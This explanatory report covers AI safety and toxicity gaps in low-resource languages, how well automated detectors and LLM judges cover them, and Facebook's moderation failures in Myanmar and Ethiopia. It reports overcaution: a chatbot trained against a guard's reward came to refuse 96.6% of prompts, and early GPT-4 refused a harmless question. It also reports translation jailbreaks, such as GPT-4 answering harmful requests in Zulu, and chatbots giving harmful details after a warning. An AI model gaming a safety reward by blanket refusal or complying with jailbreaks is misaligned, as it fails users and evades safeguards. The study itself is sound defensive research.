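# Toxicity and safety gaps in low-resource languages with few automated detectors

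## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are less safe in some languages than in others. They tend to produce more abuse in languages with little written text online, and they answer dangerous requests in those languages that they would refuse in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English but 53% of the same requests in Zulu.

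Developers rely on detectors, automated systems that score text as harmful or harmless, but few detectors work well in languages like Zulu. A Zulu speaker, though, can recognise an insult in Zulu without software. This combination bears on the wider AI safety question of whether developers manage to remove a bad behaviour because a machine can measure it or because the people using the model can see it.

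### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. In a labelled dataset, people have marked each item, for example as insulting or not.

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual measure of a language's resources. It sorts almost 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate raw text and the number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets to estimate labelled data. It counts whole datasets rather than the examples inside them because different tasks need different numbers of examples. A translation system may need millions, while a question-answering system can work with about 100,000.

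| Class | Some of its languages | Number of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Fijian, Navajo, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Bengali, Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have virtually no text to train on. Class 1 languages have some text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 languages have a few labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but too little labelled data. Few people would object to calling classes 0 to 2 low-resource, and their languages have 2.3 billion speakers in total. These counts date from 2020, but *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) still finds only seven languages in the top class after a later reclassification, and English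 is an outlier even among those seven.

Speaker numbers are a poor guide to any of this. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries. Bengali is a more extreme case, with about 265 million speakers according to *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions. Yet *MADLAD-400* (2023), a large collection of web text, holds about as much Bengali as Basque, which has 1 million speakers according to *Remastering Divide and Remaster* (2024).

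*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) shows the same mismatch in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their training text. Czech, which has about as many speakers as Swedish, makes up 1.15% of the archive, while Arabic, with 370 million speakers, makes up 0.65%. English makes up 41%. Across more than 50 models, translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share (0.86), although newer models have narrowed the penalty for languages with small shares.

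The boundary of "low-resource" is less settled than the table suggests, and Bengali is especially hard to place. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) lists it in class 3 and *IndicTrans2* (2023) in class 5, though both cite the same scheme. Yong and colleagues treated it as a middle-resource language, while *All Languages Matter* (2023), another early safety test, put it among the lowest-resource languages it covered. A finding about "low-resource languages" can therefore refer to Zulu and Hmong in one study and Bengali in another.

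### Three different failures

Toxicity is insulting, hateful or threatening text that a model produces. A model can produce it without being asked to, even while completing an ordinary sentence.

Harmful compliance means giving a usable answer to a request that the model should refuse. Such an answer can be polite. Instructions for making a poison don't need to contain slurs, so a classifier trained to catch rude comments may well miss them.

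Models also refuse harmless requests. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version of GPT-4 was asked where to find cheap cigarettes and declined to help anyone obtain a harmful product. A later version gave a health warning and then listed places to shop. Anyone who counts only harmful answers will miss this failure, and a model that refuses everything would have a count of zero.

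Much of the literature treats toxicity and safety failures as one problem. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, call safety failures and the eliciting of toxic text "two views of the same problem". Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, cover both with a single definition, in which a safe model avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content and stays useful. Combining them is convenient for a survey but makes it harder to determine which failures developers can fix, because a training method may remove one kind of failure and leave another unchanged, and because detecting rudeness is a different task from detecting dangerous instructions.

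The safety gap for each of these failures is the failure rate in a given language minus the rate in English. GPT-4's gap for Zulu in 2023 was 52 percentage points, if every reply that engaged with the harmful request counts as compliance.

### How a model learns what to refuse

In pretraining, the developer trains a network on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This task doesn't separate decent text from vile text, so the model learns from both. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found a significant amount of abuse in the web text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and concluded that models acquire toxicity from such material. Pretraining also largely determines how well the model handles each language. The dataset *MADLAD-400* has about seventeen times as much Bengali as Zulu, and even Bengali has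 little text for its number of speakers.

Safety post-training covers whatever the developer does after pretraining to make the model refuse dangerous requests and keep a civil tone. In the simplest part, people write good replies and the model learns to imitate them. For GPT-4, OpenAI also used a detector during training. The detector was GPT-4 itself, which used a written rubric to classify each reply, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusals on harmful prompts, but it also rewarded answers on prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmless, which kept the model from learning to always refuse.

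Preference tuning trains on pairs of replies, one marked better, so that the model comes to favour the better kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs a second network, the reward model, learned to give each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Write *y*₊ for the preferred reply in a pair and *y*₋ for the other. Training then made the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the pairs:

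−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, then shifted the model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The tuning took about a sixtieth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

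More than 96% of the data for InstructGPT was English. The model could still follow instructions in French, though it often replied in English when the instruction was in another language. Following French instructions is an example of cross-lingual transfer, where a change learned from data in one language also appears in others. Models rely heavily on transfer because preference data still come mainly from a few high-resource languages, as Dan and colleagues note. For many languages, transfer may provide most of the safety training.

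### How toxicity fell in English

Measuring toxicity was the first step in reducing it in English model output. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each one in half, and had models continue from the first half. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers rude or unreasonable comments that tend to drive people out of a conversation. Researchers could use the tool for free from 2017 on. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, written ahead of the tool's closure at the end of 2026, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) count 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text.

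Given 25 attempts at each opening, GPT-3 wrote something toxic at least once for half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on non-toxic documents cut the rate on harmless openings from 48% to 23%, while banning a list of swearwords and slurs cut it only to 43%. A detector both sorted the training documents and scored the results. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this practice because training can then reward the classifier's errors instead of exposing them.

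InstructGPT came two years later and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, a modest gain that appeared only when the prompt told it to be respectful. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness during training and had not yet taught the model to refuse. A more obedient model can be safer or more dangerous depending on what people ask of it, which is a good practical reason to distinguish toxicity from compliance.

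GPT-4 was a larger step. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and was 82% less likely to answer requests for disallowed content. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an outside test from the same year, also noted the low toxicity of both models.

These figures cannot all be compared directly. Gehman and colleagues counted an opening as a failure if any one of 25 continuations was toxic, so their percentages are far higher than a rate per reply. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective and did not announce every update. When other researchers rescored the same *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more reliable because both numbers come from one evaluation. Toxicity in English almost certainly fell a lot,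 but these figures cannot show exactly how much it fell from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

It is harder to establish why toxicity fell in English. English had a free detector that agreed with the researchers' judgements 80% of the time on a sample of GPT-2's output. It also had contractors who read and ranked the replies, paying customers whose prompts OpenAI trained on, and a very large public that could read whatever the models wrote. Because developers had both the detector and these people throughout, the English record cannot show whether one of them reduced toxicity or whether both were needed.

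### Two hypotheses

A fix is durable if the failure rate falls and stays low in later models. The detector hypothesis is that developers durably fix the failures that an automated detector can score, because they can easily measure those failures and train against them. The visibility hypothesis is that developers durably fix the failures that users can recognise without special tools, because complaints and lost business push developers to act.

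Low-resource languages seem to separate the two supposed causes, automated detection and visibility to speakers. A failure in Zulu is hard to score automatically but easy for a Zulu speaker to recognise. If detectors are what matters, the safety gap in Zulu should persist until someone builds a good Zulu detector, even if speakers can plainly see the problem. If visibility is what matters, the gap should close as Zulu speakers start using the models, with or without a detector. Bengali ought to be an even better case for the visibility hypothesis, since it has about twice as many speakers as German to notice failures.

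## When a language counts as covered by a detector

Testing the detector hypothesis requires knowing which languages have a detector, and a list of supported languages is a poor guide. A language has nominal coverage if it appears on such a list, and effective coverage if the detector separates harmful from harmless text in that language about as well as native speakers do. Even a detector that works well has no effect unless a developer runs it on text in that language.

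A moderation tool's documentation can list a language even if the tool can do little with it. Azure's *Language support*, a documentation page for a text moderation tool in Microsoft's cloud service, has a table that lists Bengali with a tick for language detection but none for profanity. The tool can identify a comment as Bengali but cannot check it for swearwords.

### Five places to use a detector

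Developers can use a detector to filter pretraining text, label preference data or give reward during training, block a model's replies, grade evaluations, and monitor traffic after release. The harm a detector's mistake does depends on which of these uses it occurs in.

| Use | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining text | The model learns from abusive text | The model loses ordinary text |
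| Labelling preferences or giving reward | A harmful reply earns a reward | The model learns to avoid harmless replies |
| Blocking replies | The user receives a harmful reply | The user loses a harmless one |
| Grading evaluations | The failure rate looks too low | The failure rate looks too high |
| Monitoring traffic | The developer never hears of the failure | Reviewers waste time |

Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have filtered training text with Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Perspective too often flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs as toxic, so the filter removes a disproportionate share of such text, and the resulting models are worse at interpreting language from the people who write this way. Over-flagging in a low-resource language could do more damage because there is so little text to begin with.

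The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that training a model against a detector can remove the failure that the detector scores while making an unscored failure much worse. Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Its developers trained a small chatbot with a reward of 1 for each reply that the guard labeled safe and 0 for any other. The share of safe replies, as graded by a different model, rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the share of test prompts that the chatbot refused rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the developers added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, 86.5% of replies were safe and only 5.3% were refusals.

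Blocking leaves the model itself unchanged. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the chatbot generates it. Combined with software that goes back and rewrites flagged passages, it raised the share of safe replies from 47.5% to 85.7%. The model can still write unsafe replies, though, and more of them would reach users if the developer removed the guard or if a user wrote in a language the guard handles poorly.

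Monitoring can operate at a large scale. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including comments at the New York Times and Vox Media. AI developers seem to publish much less about the languages in which they monitor their own chatbots, so actual use is the hardest kind of coverage for outsiders to establish.

### What is on the lists

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages. Eleven are European: Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. The other seven are Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Hindi and Hinglish, which is Hindi mixed with English, usually in Latin letters. All except Hinglish belong to class 3 or higher in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, so the list includes no language that everyone would call low-resource. Bengali, Swahili and Zulu are missing.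 According to *A New Generation of Perspective API*, the classifier for these languages is a single multilingual model that processes characters instead of tokens.

This coverage is due to end on 31 December 2026, the last day of service given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool. It offers no direct help with moving to another one. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, covers seven languages. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will still be able to study Perspective, but they won't be able to score new text with it.

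Perspective is a toxicity detector, and it does badly on harmful requests. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall (the share of harmful items caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of mostly toxic prompts, Perspective scored 97 in English and 82 in the other languages. On the harmful requests from *All Languages Matter*, it scored 28 in English and 7 in the other languages under one set of labels. A language can therefore have a working detector for toxicity but none for harmful requests.

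PolyGuard, the guard model that Kumar and colleagues built, handles both kinds of text. It covers 17 languages, the same ones as Perspective except that it drops Hinglish and Indonesian and adds Thai. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million come from an English dataset. Most of these are machine translations that keep the labels of the English originals. The rest of the training examples are real conversations between people and chatbots.

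Copying labels across languages is a reasonable shortcut if translation preserves harm, and Kumar and colleagues tested whether it does. Three speakers of each language judged 50 examples, in English and in translation. The majority verdicts on the two versions agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual annotators agreed with one another much less (0.46), so human judgment is not a very firm standard either. The test also covered only harm first expressed in English. Translated examples will not include the slurs, allusions and spellings that Thai or Czech speakers invent.

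Meta's Llama Guard has a shorter list of languages. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety test for Polish, they are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

Qwen3Guard's list is by far the longest, at 119 languages and dialects, but its safety training is much narrower. Chinese and English make up 49% of its 1.19 million training examples, and eleven other named languages bring the total to 94%. The rest share the remaining 5.64%, or about 67,000 examples. The developers had little multilingual safety data, so they machine-translated their material into 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the guard probably relies on cross-lingual transfer from the general model it is built on. The published tests cover 40 languages for prompts and 17 for replies, which leaves at least 79 languages without any score.

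Several newer guard models cover more languages or types of input. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers English and ten South Asian languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) handles images as well as text. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BabelGuard, a guard for 13 language settings, including Arabic and Turkish, none of them low-resource.

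| Detector | Kind | Languages claimed | Bengali on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxicity classifier | 18 | No |
| Llama Guard | Guard model | 8 | No |
| PolyGuard | Guard model | 17 | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 119 | Unclear |
| BabelGuard | Guard model | 13 | No |
| IndicGuard | Guard model | 11 | Yes |

Bengali no longer clearly lacks a detector, which complicates its use as a test case. Since *IndicGuard* in June 2026, it has had a guard model trained on Bengali safety data. It is still unclear how much everyday Bengali any guard can handle. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that the work on PolyGuard and a similar guard does not directly study Bengali in Latin letters, Bengali mixed with English, or regional varieties, and a good deal of online Bengali takes those forms.

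### How detectors perform in languages they list

German is one of the seven best-resourced languages, but Perspective still scores it inaccurately. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about Covid vaccines and machine translations of those tweets into English. On Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the English translations. Translation barely changed the scores of Italian tweets. A platform that used Perspective to remove toxic posts would, on average, remove four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

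The cause of the high German scores is unknown. Nogara and colleagues found no specific words behind them, and tweets without umlauts scored much like tweets with them. A few exact values made up more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault inside the model. Lee, in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, puts the bias at 8.5%, but the underlying figure is a difference of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is large because a typical tweet scores far below 0.1.

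Perspective also scores some abuse too low in languages it supports. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

Guard models show similar unevenness. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) beat the strongest earlier guard by 5 points of F1 on PolyGuard's 17-language test, but it missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. These figures may overstate its performance, because its developers generated extra training data from the kinds of example it had failed on in the same test. The report on its predecessor, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), suggests why English results are a weak guide to other languages: a guard may understand a language well enough but not have been trained to distinguish safe from unsafe content in it.

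The most direct test of effective coverage compares detectors with native speakers on the same text. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, made this comparison in October 2026 for five open systems in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The sentences came from existing test sets that native speakers had written or checked. In each language, about 140 sentences expressed hate without any slur, swearword or open insult. Another 882 to 973 were harmless but resembled hate, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it.

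Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gave a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A system that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The human annotators answered only yes or no, so the researchers averaged the share of hateful sentences they labelled correctly and the share of harmless sentences they labelled correctly, which is equivalent to the same measure for yes-or-no answers.

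| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
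| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across five systems and eleven languages, the system performed reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. By this strict standard, hardly any detector effectively covered any language, including English.

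The stronger guards improved on the small one in almost every language except those where it was weakest. Across nine languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large one and PolyGuard. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, all three guards stayed near chance. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

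Arabic and Hindi are both on PolyGuard's training list, and both have many speakers and more text than most languages. Script is probably a large part of the problem for Hindi, because translation software normally writes it in Devanagari while many people type it in Latin letters. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful sentences in Latin-letter Hindi, but it also raised fewer false alarms there than in any other language, so someone who checked only for false alarms would wrongly conclude that it treated Hindi speakers especially well. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones.

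The test is limited because its sentences are deliberately hard and concern hate speech, while the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots and the replies. Sabadin and colleagues also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in how people view existing tools, but they published their code and every system's outputs. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the results for Zulu or Hmong might well be worse.

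Some evidence suggests that coverage can spread more easily than this. *CREST* (2025) describes guard models that had F1 scores nearly as high in low-resource languages absent from their training as in the training languages. The large Qwen3Guard scored 83.9 on RTP-LX across 30 less prominent languages, against 92.1 in English. If those scores reflect a real ability to tell harmful text from harmless text, a guard may not need much safety data in each language.

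However, F1 can make a detector look better than it is, because it doesn't count harmless text that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Results for Llama Guard 3 in *SingGuard* (2026), another guard model's report, imply that about three quarters of the RTP-LX prompts count as harmful. On that mix, a detector that flagged every prompt would score about 86, slightly above Qwen3Guard's 83.9. Qwen3Guard doesn't flag everything, but it could still raise many false alarms and get this score. The score also counts prompts that the guard labels "controversial" as unsafe. When they count as safe, the average for the 30 languages drops to 43.9 and the English score to 74.8.

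*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that one model reached an F1 of 98.56 on its English test. The paper calls such scores "a deceptive ceiling" that does not carry over to low-resource languages.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a general language model instructed to grade another model's replies, has no separate list of supported languages. It will grade text in any language it can more or less read, so its nominal coverage is almost unlimited.

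Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries, together with the European Union, compared one such judge with human annotators. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), two chatbots answered prompts in ten languages, and the judge and the annotators each decided whether every reply was acceptable. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on at most 5%.

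This ranking does not match the amount of text in each language. Japanese is in the top class for text but has the worst figure, while Swahili has one of the best. The prompts may partly explain this. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules, caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tried them, and the Cantonese test did not include any.

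The judge and human annotators disagreed most often when a chatbot began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted the reply because of the warning, an error that makes a model look safer than it is. In one example, someone asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The chatbot mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would require, and the judge approved the reply while the human annotator did not.

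Some of the disagreement may come from the human annotators, since most languages had few of them and some teams may have been stricter than others. The exercise also used a single judge, chosen partly for its cost. Newer judges may do better, but they still disagree with people. Zhao and colleagues labeled their test data with five recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept only the examples on which at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with those labels only 81.6% of the time, even in well-resourced languages, although many of the examples were deliberately borderline.

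### Translating into English first

A developer can also translate text into English and run an English detector on the result. This nominally covers every language that has translation software, and it lets the developer use the best detectors available.

The German study gives the idea some support, because translation removed the inflated scores. But Nogara and colleagues had no human labels for the tweets, so they could show that the two sets of scores differed but not how accurate the English ones were. A translator that softened insults would also lower the scores. The Italian tweets' scores rose slightly in translation, by a median of 0.006, which suggests that softening was not the main cause.

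Translation is the weak point for low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues found that its quality closely follows a language's share of web text, so the method is likely to be least reliable where other detectors are scarce. During the institutes' exercise, translation software kept drifting from Cantonese into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct its output heavily. Zhao and colleagues warn that translation often loses the local expressions and cultural meanings that safety judgements depend on. Kumar and colleagues' check is more encouraging, but it covered 16 fairly well-resourced languages and started from English. For Zulu or Lao, someone would have to compare the results with native speakers' judgements before calling the language effectively covered.

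### How a weak detector distorts the gap

A detector's errors affect a measured failure rate in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Let *p* be the true share of a model's replies that are harmful. The detector flags some of the harmful replies, in proportion to its recall, and some of the harmless ones, in proportion to its false-positive rate. Adding the two gives:

flagged rate = recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

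Suppose that a model fails equally often in three languages, on 4% of replies, but that the detector works differently in each.

| Detector in this language | Recall | False-positive rate | True failure rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4% | 4.56% |
| Misses most failures | 0.40 | 0.01 | 4% | 2.56% |
| Misses most failures and over-flags | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4% | 11.2% |

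If the first row is English, the second language looks safer than English and the third looks more than twice as dangerous, though the model behaves the same in all three. A weak detector can therefore hide a safety gap or make one appear where none exists. The false-positive rate mostly determines which happens, because harmless replies are much more common than harmful ones.

These values are realistic. *SingGuard* reports a recall of just 0.29 for Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX. The figures in *HaloGuard 2.0* imply that its guard has an overall recall of about 0.93 and a false-positive rate of about 0.06 across the 17 languages. At a true failure rate of 4%, even that guard would flag 9.6% of replies. It would also miss more harmful replies in Hindi than in English, catching about 31 out of 40 in Hindi and 38 out of 40 in English.

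The same errors can hide an improvement. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 4% to 2%, the flagged rate falls from 4.56% to 2.78% with the good detector. With the detector that misses most failures and over-flags, it falls only from 11.2% to 10.6%. The developer could easily mistake that change for noise and might then abandon a method that worked.

Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how large they are. Rearranging the formula gives:

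*p* = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the third row of the table, that is (0.112 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or 4%. But recall and the false-positive rate can be reliably estimated only from a sample of replies in the language concerned, labelled by native speakers.

The correction fails when a detector is close to guessing, because recall and the false-positive rate are then almost equal. On the hard sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, the large Qwen3Guard had a recall of 0.23 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. With those error rates, if the true failure rate rose from 4% to 20%, the flagged rate would rise only from 20.0% to 20.5%.

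## Who can see a safety failure in a language with few detectors

Where a detector performs little better than chance, people have to notice the failures instead, but noticing a failure does not by itself change the model.

A failure can be visible in three senses. User visibility means the person in the conversation can recognise the failure without special tools. Public visibility means people outside the conversation, such as journalists, campaigners or regulators, learn of the failure and can put pressure on the company. Developer visibility means people who can change the model learn of the failure.

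Most of the evidence comes from social media, where detectors scan what users write rather than what a model writes. Years before chatbots had this problem, speakers of Burmese and Amharic could plainly see harmful posts on Facebook that the company's software could not detect. The comparison with chatbots has one large weakness, which is that a chatbot's failure is less likely to become public. Thousands of people may read a hateful Facebook post, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's reply.

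### Each kind of visibility without the others

Users can see a safety failure that never reaches the company. Culliford and Heath (2021), in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*, describe a defect in Facebook's reporting system that hid the text accompanying some photos and videos. If a user reported a death threat in that text, the review system would not receive it. Facebook fixed the defect in 2020.

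The company can also know of a failure that users and the public cannot see. Facebook's staff knew in 2020 that it had no hate-speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. Ethiopians saw the hateful posts but could not tell that Facebook had no software to detect them. The public found out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents.

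It is rarer for the public to learn of a failure that users have not seen, but investigators can expose one. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements to Facebook that called for the murder of members of Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups. Facebook's systems approved them all, PBS reported. The advertisements never ran, so no user could have complained about them. Global Witness told Meta, Facebook's parent company, about these results. It apparently had not done so after a similar test in Burmese that March, so Meta may have learned of that failure only when the public did.

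Some failures may go unnoticed. Digital Trends, a technology news site, describes machine translations into or out of Tigrinya, a language of northern Ethiopia and Eritrea, that confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient might well find the insecticides odd, but the wrong disease is much harder to spot because the sentence still makes sense.

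### Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR kept control of the text of its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which drew on talks with about 60 people affected by the platform or familiar with its effects. Facebook had around 20 million users in the country but no staff there. Some users spread hatred of Muslims, particularly the Rohingya minority, and BSR found links between posts and offline violence, though it thought the exact relationship was poorly understood.

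Local organisations could see the problems and had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. One person told BSR that the company took real action only after four years of appeals, when the organisations' public letter attracted attention. Some also felt that Facebook had handed them moderation work they had no resources to do.

Facebook then moved fairly quickly. By August 2018 it employed 60 Myanmar-language experts and expected to have at least 100 by the end of the year. It banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the armed forces, and was building detection software that worked in Burmese. When the assessment appeared, Alex Warofka (2018), a Facebook employee, conceded in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* that the company had not done enough before 2018.

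Facebook's main evidence of improvement was that software found 52% of the hate speech the company removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% two quarters earlier. This percentage leaves out hate speech that stayed on the site. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts, the software finds 52 of them, and reviewers remove another 48 after complaints. The figure would be 52% even though 900 hateful posts stayed up.

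The same problem affects the worldwide 97% figure that Facebook used to cite, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. If a language has no classifier and few people who review complaints, Facebook removes little hate speech in it, and that language hardly affects the percentage.

Publicity did not lead to full detector coverage of Burmese either. Culliford and Heath found that in 2020 Facebook still had no classifier for misinformation in the language. The company's systems also failed the 2022 test with Burmese advertisements. Global Witness argued that Burmese and Amharic should be among the languages Facebook handles best, given what had already happened in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

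### How many languages Facebook's classifiers covered

In October 2021 Facebook told Reuters that it used AI to find hate speech in more than 50 languages. Its users were posting in more than 160. The company offered menus and prompts in over 110 languages but published its rules on what people may post in only about half of them. It declined to say how many countries it had no working hate-speech classifier for.

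The figure of 50 comes from a public statement by the company. The leaked documents that Culliford and Heath saw are more useful for the gaps they identify in particular languages, though the company disputed some of these gaps or said it had since filled them.

| Language | What internal documents recorded | What Facebook said in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic, Oromo | No hate-speech classifier in 2020 | It now had detection for both |
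| Hindi | No classifiers, in a document probably from 2021 | Hate speech since 2018, violence and incitement since 2021 |
| Bengali | No classifiers, in the same document | Hate speech since 2020, violence and incitement since 2021 |
| Urdu | No classifiers in 2021 | It now had one for hate speech |
| Pashto | No classifiers in 2021 | Still none for hate speech |

Employees wrote that much anti-Muslim content in India went unflagged because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, but the company says it already had hate-speech classifiers in both languages at the time. The employees may have meant classifiers for violence and incitement, which the company didn't add until 2021. Or the hate-speech classifiers may have existed but caught so little that staff did not count them.

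Facebook said it chose where to use AI according to the size of the market and the risks in the country, but Haugen said, in comments carried by the US broadcaster KTVZ, that the company usually added a language "under crisis conditions". Awareness inside the company was not enough to get a classifier built. The Wire reports that staff and outside researchers had pointed out several times that there was none for Assamese, a language of north-east India.

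### Ethiopia

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 and lasted two years. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) examines Facebook's role in the hatred of Tigrayans during the war. Its central case shows that a warning can be passed along and still have no effect.

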